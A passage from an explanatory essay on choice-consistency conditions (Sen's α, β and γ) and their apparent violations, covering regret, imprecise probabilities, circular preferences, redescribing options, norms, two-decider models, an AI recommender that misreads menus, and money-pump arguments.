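These pairwise choices form a cycle. When all three options are available, she takes nothing in protest. This breaks α because she would take the other option if the meal were removed. Her aim is easy to understand. Refusing food expresses something only if the food was worth having, so the value of eating nothing depends on what else she could have done.

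How a menu came about can matter too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe work by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu on agents who refuse every option in protest at how the menu arose. Suppose a man reads the government's newspaper when several papers are on sale, but stops reading newspapers when the government bans the others. He might have kept reading it if the others had gone bankrupt. The menu is the same in both cases, but he chooses differently, so no choice function defined on menus alone can describe him.

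This reason applies only where the act of choosing or refusing has some value of its own. It would not easily justify changing one's choice between two insurance policies when a third is added.

### Regret

An agent may also care about how far its choice falls short of the best it could have had. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report an example from Luce and Raiffa in which an arbitrator divides gains between two parties and tries not to let one of them bear all the disappointment. Suppose the parties can share ten units in any way, and the arbitrator makes each party fall short of the most it could get by the same amount. She gives five to each. If a new rule limits the first party to five, an equal split would leave the first party with no shortfall and the second with a shortfall of five. She now gives the first party 2.5 and the second 7.5, so that each falls short by 2.5. The equal split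 is still available but she no longer chooses it, so α fails.

Minimax regret applies a similar idea to a single agent that does not know which state of the world it is in. The agent's regret in a state is the difference between what it gets and the most it could have got from the same menu in that state. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret across states is smallest.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret in {a, b} | Largest regret in {a, b, c} |
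|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| b | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| c | 0 | 9 | not available | 8 |

The agent takes a from {a, b}. Adding c raises the best payoff in state 2 from 6 to 9, which increases a's largest regret from 4 to 7. The largest regret for b is still 5, from state 1, so the agent now takes b. These choices break α. They also break γ, because the agent also takes a from {a, c}. And they break β, because b and c tie in {b, c}, with a largest regret of 3 each, but only b is acceptable when a is added.

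The rule also depends on the gaps between payoffs. If b paid 7.5 in state 2 instead of 6, the order of the payoffs would stay the same, but a's largest regret in {a, b} would rise to 5.5 and the agent would choose b. Minimax regret therefore fails ordinality with respect to payoffs. Maximizing expected payoff fails it too, but it ranks the options the same way in every menu, because adding c does not change the expected payoffs of the other options.

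How good a reason regret is depends on what the agent means by it. If the agent will feel bad about missing the 9, avoiding that feeling is an aim like any other. Minimax regret is harder to defend as a rule for choosing under ignorance, because adding c does not make either state more likely or change the payoffs of a and b. An agent could avoid this problem by measuring regret against a fixed benchmark, but it would then count missing a payoff as a loss even when no available option offered it.

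Even if we accept minimax regret, it does not justify every kind of menu dependence. An added option affects regret only if it is the best available in some state, so one that is worse than an existing option in every state changes nothing. If we treat rating and resolution like two states, the rule gives no reason to switch cameras when a third appears that is worse than the 9-megapixel camera on both.

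### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Suppose option a pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, b pays 0 and 1, and c pays 0.4 in both. The agent has no opinion about the odds. If p is the probability of the first state, the expected payoffs are p for a, 1 − p for b and 0.4 for c. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for such cases called E-admissibility, where E stands for expectation. Under this rule, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected payoff for at least one probability that the agent has not ruled out.

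When only a and c are available, c is best if p is below 0.4 and a is best if p is above 0.4, so both are acceptable. Both b and c are acceptable in {b, c} for the same reason. But when all three are available, a or b has an expected payoff of at least 0.5 whatever p is, so c is never best, which breaks γ. The rule also breaks β, since a and c are both acceptable in {a, c}, but of the two only a remains acceptable when b is added. The rule satisfies α, because an option that is best for some probability is still best for that probability when other options are removed.

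A good argument for rejecting c is that the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between a and b, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state, better than c's 0.4. It cannot do this when only one of a and b is available. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane cite a general theorem by David Pearce in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, which states that if an option is not best for any probability, some random mixture of the other options is better in every state.

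Allowing imprecise beliefs doesn't always require giving up γ. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules on this example, for an agent that thinks p is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Rule | What it accepts | Acceptable from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The options with the highest worst-case expected payoff | c |
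| Maximality | Every option that no other single option beats for all the probabilities | a, b, c |
| E-admissibility | Every option that is best for at least one of the probabilities | a, b |

Γ-maximin gives every option a fixed score, so it satisfies α and β. Maximality uses a fixed relation between pairs, so it satisfies α and γ. Only E-admissibility requires the agent to look at more than two options at once. This difference often disappears if the menu also includes every random mixture of its options. The coin toss then beats c in a direct comparison, so maximality also rejects c. Schervish and colleagues show that maximality and E-admissibility always agree on such menus if the agent's set of probabilities is convex (it contains every average of its members) and contains its boundary. They also give an example in which part of the boundary is missing and the two rules disagree.

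Seidenfeld and colleagues define a coherent choice function by generalizing E-admissibility. The agent has a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, and accepts an option exactly when it maximizes expected utility under at least one pair. Their axioms include α and the condition on removing unacceptable options, which together amount to path independence. Other axioms cover mixtures, continuity and dominance. The axioms do not include γ, and choices from two-option menus no longer determine choices from larger menus.

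Choices between pairs can also fail to reveal differences in belief. Suppose one agent is sure that p is either 0.25 or 0.75, while another thinks it could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Under E-admissibility they make the same choices from every pair of gambles. Now suppose they can choose from a, b and a new option d that pays 0.6 in both states. The second agent accepts d, because a and b are each worth only 0.5 if p is 0.5. The first rejects d, because either a or b is worth 0.75 at each value of p it considers possible. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any two different sets of probabilities, there is a menu from which they lead to different choices.

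But the first agent's rejection of d is open to question. A coin toss between a and b is worth only 0.5, so the argument against c does not work against d. A cautious person who did not know which hypothesis was true might well want a guaranteed 0.6. The mixture argument supports E-admissibility best when the agent's set of probabilities has no gaps. Seidenfeld and colleagues allow gaps because an agent may be sure that two events are independent but unsure how likely either is, and averaging two of its probability distributions can produce one in which the events are no longer independent.

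The later *Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, de Cooman and Miranda, 2017) keeps α but does not require continuity, and it makes the mixture axiom optional because that axiom conflicts with maximality. Under Seidenfeld and colleagues' version of the axiom, an agent must reject c from a menu if it would reject c after all mixtures of the menu's options were added. That seems reasonable for an agent that can always toss a coin to choose between options.

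Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical*, give an interpretation that makes the failure of γ easier to understand. The agent has a true preference order, possibly incomplete, but we may know only that it belongs to a certain set of orders. We reject an option when we know that something on the menu is preferred to it. We might know that either a or b is preferred to c without knowing which. That is enough to reject c from {a, b, c} but not from {a, c} or {b, c}. α still holds because adding options to a menu doesn't remove whatever is preferred to c.

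An observer can still make predictions from these weaker axioms. In an example from Decadt and colleagues, a tomato company does not know whether the government will let it deliver a foreign order. Its adviser once chose a plan that pays −4 if delivery is possible and 8 if it is not, over a plan that pays 3 and 1. He gave up 7 in the first case to gain 7 in the second. The company must now choose between plans that pay (−3, 4), (0, 1) and (4, −3). Under their axioms, preferences depend only on the differences between payoffs, and multiplying those differences by a positive number does not change the preferences. Choosing the first plan gives up 3 to gain 3 compared with the second, and gives up 7 to gain 7 compared with the third. So the adviser's earlier choice commits him to (−3, 4), and an observer can predict this without working out his probabilities.

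Imprecise beliefs are a good reason to break β and γ when the evidence does not determine the odds. They do not justify the choices of the agent in the first table, which break α.

### Value that depends on the comparison

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that even circular preferences can be rational when the agent is fully informed and no norm is involved. In one example, Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca for $6. A $2 difference hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference does. Baumann illustrates this by giving a number to each difference in taste and in price and adding the two.

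| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti and pizza to saltimbocca. Differences in taste add up in the usual way, while two differences of $2 count for far less than one of $4. Baumann does not defend all cycles. In his view, someone who judged fruit only by its taste and still had circular preferences would be irrational. He also excludes cycles that contain both good and bad options, since otherwise Fred could prefer something bad to something good.

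An obvious reply is that Fred should value each meal separately and then compare the values, which would make a cycle impossible. Baumann answers that options have no value on their own, and that wanting something always means preferring it to something else. The disagreement is partly about what kind of relation preference is. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) describes two competing analogies. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which we can hardly imagine being circular. Paul Anand compared it with matches between sports teams, where a lower-ranked team may be particularly well suited to beating the champions.

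Fred does not fit the sports analogy very well. Teams can beat one another in a circle because different strengths matter in different matches. But the $4 that puts Fred off the saltimbocca is the sum of the two $2 steps he dismissed, and he would pay it out of the same money.

Fred also has to eat something when all three meals are available. Baumann thinks a preference is only ever between two things, so rationality does not favour any of the three meals and Fred should just pick one. Whatever he picks, α fails, as it does for any agent with circular pairwise preferences. The job applicant who could not compare teaching with law also had to pick, but unlike Fred, she could choose an option without preferring another available one to it.

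The best objection concerns dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act whose result is better in every circumstance. Baumann discusses it himself. Suppose three circumstances are equally likely and Fred is offered vouchers for these meals.

| Voucher | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti | Pizza |
| B | Spaghetti | Pizza | Saltimbocca |
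| C | Pizza | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti |

In every circumstance Fred prefers what voucher A gives him to what voucher B gives him, so by dominance he should prefer A to B. By the same reasoning he should prefer B to C and C to A, even though all three vouchers give him a one-third chance of each meal.

Baumann accepts that simple dominance principles fail for agents like Fred and expects that someone can find an acceptable replacement. This is a large concession, because dominance is at least as plausible as the claim that options have value only in comparison. The objection from dominance does not assume that preferences are transitive or that anyone could exploit Fred through a series of trades. Until someone finds a replacement, Fred's case is much weaker than that of the diner or the polite guest, who can explain their choices without giving up dominance.

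## Can fuller descriptions or weaker conditions restore consistency?

The polite guest breaks α only if the apple she refuses when it is the last one is the same option as the apple she takes when there are two. Some philosophers say these are different options, because she refuses "taking the last apple" and accepts "taking one of two apples". A single ranking then accounts for both choices, with one of two apples first, nothing second, and the last apple third.

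Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that Sen's examples look inconsistent only because Sen's descriptions leave out features that matter to the choice. Other theorists keep Sen's descriptions and weaken the conditions instead. Both replies can work, but without limits, someone can use them to excuse any choices.

### Describing options as the agent sees them

In *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, Baccelli (2013) goes through Sen's examples one by one. The guest who will not take the largest slice of cake always takes the second largest if we describe the slices by their rank in size, although she seems to change her mind as slices are added. α still rules out some choices under this description, such as taking the second largest of three slices but the largest of two.

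The new description leaves far fewer menus to test. Five slices of different sizes form 26 menus that offer a choice, and only four when the slices are listed by rank, one for each number of slices from two to five. But the description fits only if the guest takes the same rank from every menu with the same number of slices, which an observer can also check.

Baccelli treats the invitation to tea differently. Suppose the guest first hears that she could have tea or cocaine, and later that only tea is on offer. She would probably stay at home both times, because she now knows what sort of host she has. A choice function covers a set of menus in no particular order, so Baccelli argues that we should record her choices only after she has learned all she can from the menus. Her choices then satisfy α. He admits that this treats all the menus as parts of one situation. If each menu is a separate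 hypothetical case, she can reasonably keep her original choices.

A person who fasts in protest would rather face a menu with a full meal than one without, because only the first lets her refuse something. This preference between menus satisfies α, although her choices from the menus still violate it.

Baccelli concludes that a coherent agent may always satisfy α at some level of description, but that nobody can find the right level without knowing what the agent cares about. He imagines a twin of the polite guest who has the same beliefs and makes the same choices, but has no interest in manners. Only the guest's choices are coherent. So he doubts Sen's claim that every consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. But he strengthens Sen's claim that we cannot judge consistency from choices alone, since we need to know something about the agent's preferences even to say what its options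 are.

### What happens without a limit

Suppose we put the whole menu into every description. Taking x from S becomes the pair (x, S), and the menu S becomes S⁺, the set of all pairs (x, S) with x in S. If S and T are different menus, S⁺ and T⁺ have no option in common, because their pairs differ in the second entry. The conditions then hold whatever the agent chooses.

- α and β apply when one menu contains another. S⁺ contains T⁺ only if S and T are the same menu, and then both conditions hold trivially.
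- γ applies when an option is acceptable in each of two menus. No option belongs to both S⁺ and T⁺ unless S and T are the same menu, and then γ holds trivially as well.

There is even a utility function, which assigns (x, S) the number 1 if x is acceptable in S and 0 if it is not. In every menu, the options with the highest number are exactly the acceptable ones. The agent in the first table, who takes a from {a, b} and b from {a, b, c}, now counts as maximizing utility, and so does an agent with circular pairwise preferences. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the conditions are no longer of interest, because violating them has become logically impossible.

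Transitivity loses its content in the same way. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman imagines that Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" are different options, x₁ and x₂, then Jack prefers x₁ to y, y to z and z to x₂, which is not a cycle. To count his preferences as a cycle, we need a principle that requires him to be indifferent between x₁ and x₂.

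### Where to stop dividing options

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' framework makes the choice of description explicit. For each option x, we sort the menus that contain x into groups and treat taking x from any menu in the same group as the same act. Putting all the menus in one group gives the original theory, while putting each menu in its own group gives the empty version.

The useful cases are in between. Suppose a basket can hold up to three apples. We might treat taking an apple from two as the same as taking it from three, but different from taking the only one. The guest can then refuse the last apple without breaking α. But α still requires that if she would take a particular apple from a basket of three, she would also be willing to take it when one of the others is gone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that choices which satisfied α or the weak axiom before grouping still satisfy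 it afterwards, so grouping can only make the conditions easier to satisfy.

The framework does not determine the groups. Hausman quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that a description must include "everything that matters to the agent". Whether a cup of coffee is better than a bottle of beer depends on the time of day and the weather, so a useful description includes them. For a polite guest, it also includes whether the apple is the last one. But suppose we infer only from the choices of the agent in the first table that the presence of c matters to it. We would then count "a with c present" as a separate option, and we could excuse any other violation in the same way. Arrow's rule helps only if we have other evidence of what the agent cares about.

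Neumann limits what descriptions can contain. They should include the non-normative features that an agent needs to apply its decision rule, but not the norm itself. For example, a description can say that an apple is the only one in the basket, but not that taking it would be rude. Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw a similar line. They treat taking the last pear and taking a pear after the hostess has said how fondly she grew the apples as different acts, even though the two may be equally rude. Neumann's limit prevents us from defining an option as whatever the agent ought to refuse. By itself, it does not exclude the agent in the first table, whose rule might be "take a unless c is there", because applying that rule requires only the non-normative fact that c is there.

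The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks that descriptions fit what the agent believes or perceives. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she defends treating preferences as patterns of choice rather than states of mind. But she accepts that if we described options in ways the agent could not recognize, an ordinary change of belief would look like inconsistency. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) calls this concession a limited mentalism about options. If the guest has not noticed a second apple behind the pears, she believes she is refusing the last one, and we should describe her choice that way. The requirement excludes features that an agent cannot detect, but it cannot exclude the menu, which an agent normally sees when choosing.

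Thoma also observes that decision theory divides options much more finely than everyday talk. People say they want coffee, while the theory deals with preferences for coffee in the morning, when one is not running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Hausman thinks she makes too much of what is only an idealization. They disagree about how literally to take very fine descriptions, and neither position determines which differences an agent is entitled to care about.

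John Broome's rule, which Hausman quotes, addresses this by counting two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference between them could give a rational agent a reason to prefer one. It is reasonable to prefer taking one of two apples to taking the last one, so these are different outcomes. Taking one of two apples is the same outcome as taking one of three, since it is hard to think of a reason to care about the difference. If a and b are insurance policies and c is a third policy that the agent would never buy, taking a is normally the same outcome whether or not c is on offer, so the rule correctly implies that the agent in the first table breaks α.

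Broome's is the only one of these limits that handles both cases correctly and needs only a judgement about reasons, but people may disagree about that judgement. Baumann's Fred, for example, has preferences among three meals that run in a circle. Broome's rule treats "pizza instead of saltimbocca" and "pizza instead of spaghetti" as different outcomes if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Someone who thinks meals have value only in comparison may say that it is, while someone who thinks each meal has its own value will say that it is not. The rule therefore moves their dispute from whether Fred's preferences are consistent to how his options should be described.

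Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think that redescription supports Sen. We can remove the guest's inconsistency only because we already know that she cares about manners, and which ones. The same holds if we treat α as a prediction rather than a standard of rationality. A violation shows that the options are described incorrectly, that the agent would violate α even if they were described correctly, or both. A tester who fixes the descriptions in advance cannot adjust them to excuse the result, but she may have chosen the wrong ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can call choices incoherent only by assuming that her picture of the agent's concerns is correct and complete.

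### Letting a norm remove options

Bossert and Suzumura keep the original descriptions of the apples and change what it means for a ranking to account for a choice. They list the forbidden choices in a set N, where the pair (S, w) means that w may not be taken from the menu S. If x is taking nothing and y and z are apples, the norm against taking the last apple includes ({x, y}, y) but no pair for {x, y, z}. Every menu must have at least one permitted option. Choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is one fixed relation such that, from every menu, the agent takes exactly the permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option.

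The guest's choices satisfy the condition. When there is one apple, only x (taking nothing) is permitted, so her refusal doesn't show how she ranks apples. When there are two, she takes one, so she ranks it above taking nothing.

Bossert and Suzumura also prove when a complete and transitive ranking can explain the agent's choices. Say that x is revealed at least as good as y if the agent takes x from some menu in which y is permitted. Such a ranking exists exactly when, in every menu, the agent finds a permitted option x acceptable if a chain of these comparisons leads from x to every other permitted option. With no norm, this condition is an ordinary requirement of revealed preference theory.

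The conditional version still excludes some behaviour, because it requires the agent to make the same choice from any two menus with the same permitted options. Suppose the norm forbids taking the last fruit of any kind, and the basket holds two apples. Adding a single pear does not change what the guest may take, since the pear is the last of its kind. If she took an apple before but refuses one now, no ranking combined with this norm can account for her choices.

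The norm must be known beforehand for the conditions to restrict choice. Suppose N forbids, in each menu, exactly the options that the agent does not take. The agent then takes every permitted option, and a relation on which all options tie accounts for its choices. This works for any choice function, so if an observer infers the norm from the choices alone, the conditions may rule out nothing, just as with unlimited redescription.

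Bhattacharyya and colleagues object instead to the framework's assumption that the agent always obeys the norm, which rules out the man who longs for a mango enough to take the last one. The framework also fits awkwardly with the arbitrator who wants to share out disappointment, because she does not regard any division as forbidden. Their own framework handles both cases by changing the descriptions and then letting the agent weigh manners or disappointment against other things.

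Earlier models had a narrower scope. In 1996, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed that the agent takes the second-best option unless several tie for best. Bossert and Suzumura object that this rule makes little sense for a bowl with one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples need not take the orange out of politeness, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

### Two deciders

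Choices may also violate α because different people, or one person in different moods, make them. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) studies single-valued choices shared by two deciders. In one of its models, a parent lets a child choose from small menus and chooses from large ones herself. The switch need not happen at a fixed menu size, but once adding options has passed the decision from child to parent, adding more never passes it back.

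An agent's choices could have come from this arrangement if and only if they satisfy a weaker version of α. In the condition below, c(S) is the single option that the agent takes from S.

*Weak-α* requires that, for all menus B ⊂ B′ ⊆ A ⊂ A′, if c(A′) ∈ A but c(A) ≠ c(A′), and c(B′) ∈ B, then c(B) = c(B′).

α can fail at most once along a sequence of nested menus. A decider who ranks an option above everything else in A′ also ranks it above everything else in A, and so would choose it from both. Each failure of α therefore means that the decider has changed, and the model allows only one change.

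The agent in the first table satisfies Weak-α. Its choices from the pairs could have been made by a child who ranks the options a, b, c, and its choice from all three by a parent who likes b best. Every single-valued choice function on three options satisfies Weak-α, even those with circular pairwise preferences, because the model allows the child's preferences to be intransitive. A violation requires at least four options. For example, an agent that chooses a from {a, b}, b from {a, b, c} and a again from {a, b, c, d} violates Weak-α because it breaks α twice in one sequence.

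Two deciders who could hand control back and forth could still have made those choices, but they could not produce every pattern of choice. Suppose someone takes x from {x, y, z}, y when e is added, and z when d is added as well. The choices from any two of these menus violate α, so the three menus must have three different deciders. A person might choose this way by first dropping every option that another option on the menu beats under a fixed relation (e beats x, and d beats both x and y), and then taking the best of what remains in the order x, y, z, d, e.

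The hypothesis is testable only if it limits the number of deciders. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler showed in 2002 that enough rankings can account for any choices from a finite set. With two deciders, a test with five options can refute the hypothesis.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also describe a model with two rankings, in which one decides every pair and either may decide any larger menu. As an example, they suggest a person whose quick self handles simple choices and whose reflective self handles harder ones. This model excludes circular choices between pairs, so on three options it allows 18 of the 24 single-valued choice functions, including the one for the agent in the first table.

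An observer can recover only part of what the deciders want. She can infer from the first table that different deciders chose from {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and that whoever chose from the full menu likes b best. She cannot tell how that decider ranks a and c. Satisfying Weak-α also does not make an agent's choices reasonable. Someone who sensibly delegates small decisions to a child can satisfy it, but so can a shopper whose taste changes whenever a third product appears.

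### A system that misreads the menu

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) keep a single ranking and suppose that the agent misunderstands what is on the menu. In their example, a user asks an AI system for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. The system defines economics more broadly than she does and recommends an article from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

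Let I(S) be the set of options the system considers when the menu is S. The system recommends the option in I(S) that ranks highest in a fixed strict ranking, and this option need not be in S. Kops and Tsakas assume that I is monotone, meaning that if S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T). For example, the system may be wrong about what counts as economics or social science, but if economics is part of social science, then everything it considers for an economics request it also considers for a social science request.

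Monotonicity lets an observer infer preferences. Suppose the system recommends x from S and y from a larger menu T. It considered x when it read S. By monotonicity, it also considered x when it read T, so it must prefer y to x. Kops and Tsakas prove that a monotone reading and a strict ranking can account for the recommendations exactly when the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

*No Shifted Cycles:* let x₁, …, xₖ be different options, and let Sᵢ ⊂ Tᵢ be menus with c(Sᵢ) = xᵢ for each i. If c(Tᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁ for every i below k, then c(Tₖ) ≠ x₁.

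For two options x and y, this means that if enlarging one menu changes the recommendation from x to y, enlarging another cannot change it from y to x. A system that passes might still have unstable preferences, because the theorem shows only that a stable ranking combined with misreading could have produced the same recommendations.

The system's choices usually fit more than one ranking. Suppose there are three options, x, y and z, and the system recommends y when the menu is {y} and x from every other menu, even {z}. Adding x to the menu {y} changes the recommendation from y to x, which shows that the system prefers x to y. But it may never have considered z, so z could be first, second or third in its ranking. Kops and Tsakas show that in general an observer can infer only the preferences revealed by enlarging menus and those that follow by transitivity. A user could therefore agree with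 every recommendation so far even though the system's ranking differs from hers.

The ranking can be identified under a stronger condition, double monotonicity, which requires that I(S) is a subset of I(T) if and only if S is a subset of T. The only misreadings this allows are relabellings, in which the system reads each option as exactly one option and never reads two options as the same one. For instance, it might read x as y, y as z and z as x. It then reads {y, z} as {z, x}, and if it ranks x first, it recommends x, which is not available. An observer can discover the relabelling by offering each option alone, and can then work out the whole ranking from choices between pairs.

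A further condition, idempotence, requires that applying the reading to its own result changes nothing, so that I(I(S)) = I(S). The only relabelling that meets this condition leaves every option unchanged. The system then reads every menu correctly and picks the best option on it, so it satisfies the weak axiom.

Monotone misreading can explain a violation of α only if the system sometimes recommends something that is not on the menu. A system that always picks from the menu takes x when offered x alone, so x is in I({x}). By monotonicity, x is then in I(S) for every menu S that contains x. The system therefore considers everything on the menu, and since its pick is always on the menu, it takes the best option there, which satisfies α. So the model cannot explain the agent in the first table, which always takes an available option.

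Real software may also violate monotonicity. A shopping program that reads only the first page of results stops considering a product when new listings push it onto the second page. Kops and Tsakas examine the model without monotonicity, while still requiring the system to pick from the menu. Any choices that meet this requirement fit the model, because we can always suppose that the system considered only the option it took. The choices therefore reveal nothing about its ranking.

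## Does breaking the conditions make an agent exploitable?

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. If breaking a condition always exposed an agent to a money pump, that would be an argument for the condition, whichever concerns are legitimate.

### Pumping circular preferences

Donald Davidson, John McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced the argument in 1955 with an example that Levy (2014) quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Mr S can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference is a lot of money to him.

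Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version in which the victim already has the offer of a full professorship. The dean lets him pay $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship. He then has the offer he started with but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

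This works only if Mr S's preferences are strong enough to outweigh the payments. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a small amount to get the thing they prefer. Without this assumption, an agent with circular preferences could avoid exploitation by never paying.

Mr S also loses because he treats every offer as the last. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick replied that an agent who sees what is coming can stop the pump. Suppose Mr S knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop as soon as he declines one. He reasons backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. At the third offer he would pay to move from associate to full professor. So accepting the second offer would leave him a full professor who is $60 poorer, while declining it would leave him an assistant professor who is $20 poorer.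 He prefers being the assistant professor, so he would decline the second offer. He therefore accepts the first, paying $20 once for a job he prefers to the one he had.

### Pumps that survive foresight

For some years most writers took Schick's reply to be decisive. Wlodek Rabinowicz had defended it himself, but in 1997 he found a pump that foresight does not stop, which he published in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Unlike the earlier pump, this one has a persistent exploiter. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes an ice-cream seller who repeats an offer if the customer refuses it, so refusing once does not guarantee that the customer keeps what she has.

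Suppose the dean visits Mr S on three mornings. Each time, the dean offers, for one cent, to exchange Mr S's current job for the one Mr S prefers to it. Which job Mr S ends up with depends only on how many offers he accepts.

| Offers accepted | Final position |
|---|---|
| None | Full professor |
| One | Assistant professor, less 1¢ |
| Two | Associate professor, less 2¢ |
| Three | Full professor, less 3¢ |

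Mr S prefers each position to the one above it. On the third morning he will accept, whatever he has done before, because accepting moves him down a row. On the second morning he knows this, so he knows that accepting will leave him one row further down than refusing would. He therefore accepts, and by the same reasoning he accepts on the first morning. He ends up as a full professor who is three cents poorer, although he could have refused every offer and kept his three cents.

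This reasoning has a weak point because Mr S must predict, on the first morning, what he would do after refusing. According to the argument, refusing would be a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake might expect to make another. If Mr S expected certain later mistakes, refusing the first offer would be the better choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) designed the pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* to avoid this problem, and Gustafsson (2024) retells it in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*. Applied to Mr S, the pump has three steps.

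1. Mr S can pay a small sum to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. If he does not pay, he can exchange the full professorship for the associate one, and the offers end there.
3. If he declines that too, he can exchange the full professorship for the assistant one.

At the third step he would become an assistant professor. At the second step he would therefore choose between associate and assistant, and take associate. So if he does not pay at the start, he will end up as an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with slightly less money, so he pays for a position he could have kept by declining three times.

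In this pump, every choice Mr S should make by looking ahead ends the trading, so he need not trust himself to choose well after a mistake. Suppose he could reach the third step without a mistake. He would take the assistant professorship there, and he would have known this at the second step. Since he prefers associate to assistant at that step, declining the associate professorship was a mistake, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose he could reach the second step without a mistake. He would accept the associate professorship, and he would have known this at the first step. Since he prefers paying to being an associate professor at that step, not paying was a mistake, which again contradicts the assumption. If small changes in wealth do not affect his preferences, Gustafsson can add earlier steps until Mr S pays more than $1,000,000.

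These pumps work for cycles of any length, but transitivity also rules out other patterns, such as being indifferent between x and y and between y and z, yet preferring x to z. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) examines Gustafsson's method for such cases, which uses three gambles arranged like Fred's meal vouchers. In each pair, one gamble is at least as good as the other in every event and better in one event, so dominance turns the indifferences into a cycle of strict preferences.

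Mongin objects that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a climber choosing among three Alpine peaks without knowing how fit he will be next year. The climber will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will have the intransitive preferences only if he is in fair shape. Gambles that depend on his fitness then produce no cycle. So the argument against strict cycles applies to more agents than the argument for full transitivity. Gustafsson also has a money pump against incomplete preferences, which needs further assumptions.

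### What the argument assumes

Besides backward induction and the willingness to pay for what one prefers, Gustafsson lists several principles.

The most basic is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He does not claim that it is always irrational to end up with less than one could have had. Suppose a trader offers an endless series of increasing sums, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. A person who prefers more money to less must stop somewhere, and wherever she stops, she gives up a larger sum she could have had. Her preferences are clearly reasonable, so giving up a sure gain does not by itself show irrationality.

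Another principle is that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation. So it doesn't matter that few deans behave like Mr S's. The pump is meant to reveal a fault in his preferences, which are the same whether or not he meets an exploiter. Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect agents with circular preferences, but denies that this vulnerability alone shows that their preferences are irrational.

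The most controversial assumption is *decision-tree separability*. A decision tree is a diagram of all the choices an agent may face, with a branch for each option and an outcome at the end of every path. Separability says that what it is rational to choose at a point in the tree depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. So when Mr S reaches the third step, it makes no difference that he has turned down an associate professorship, or that he planned at the start to refuse everything. He has a choice between full and assistant, and he prefers assistant. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects to this assumption.

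Edward McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would now prefer to do something else. A resolute Mr S decides to decline all three offers in the last pump and keeps his job and his money. Gustafsson considers several interpretations of this. If Mr S still prefers the assistant professorship at the third step, he acts against his own preference by sticking to the plan, and his reasons for making the plan no longer apply. If he changes his preferences when he adopts the plan, he avoids the pump only by giving up the preferences that made him exploitable. If he cares about keeping to plans for its own sake, his options need a fuller description, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that.

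Rabinowicz takes a middle position, arguing that a resolute agent escapes exploitation but that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. The money pump is therefore an argument against circular preferences only if separability is also assumed. An agent with circular preferences can keep its money if it remembers what it gave up and refuses to pay for it again.

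### A pump without a cycle

The agent in the first table has no cycle to exploit, but adding c to the menu changes its choice from a to b. A trader who controls the menu can use this. Suppose the agent owns a, and a payment of a cent or two does not change its choices among a, b and c.

1. The trader offers b or c in exchange for a, at a price of 1¢. The agent can also keep a. With all three available, it takes b.
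2. The trader withdraws c and offers to return a in exchange for b, for another 1¢. With only a and b available, it takes a.

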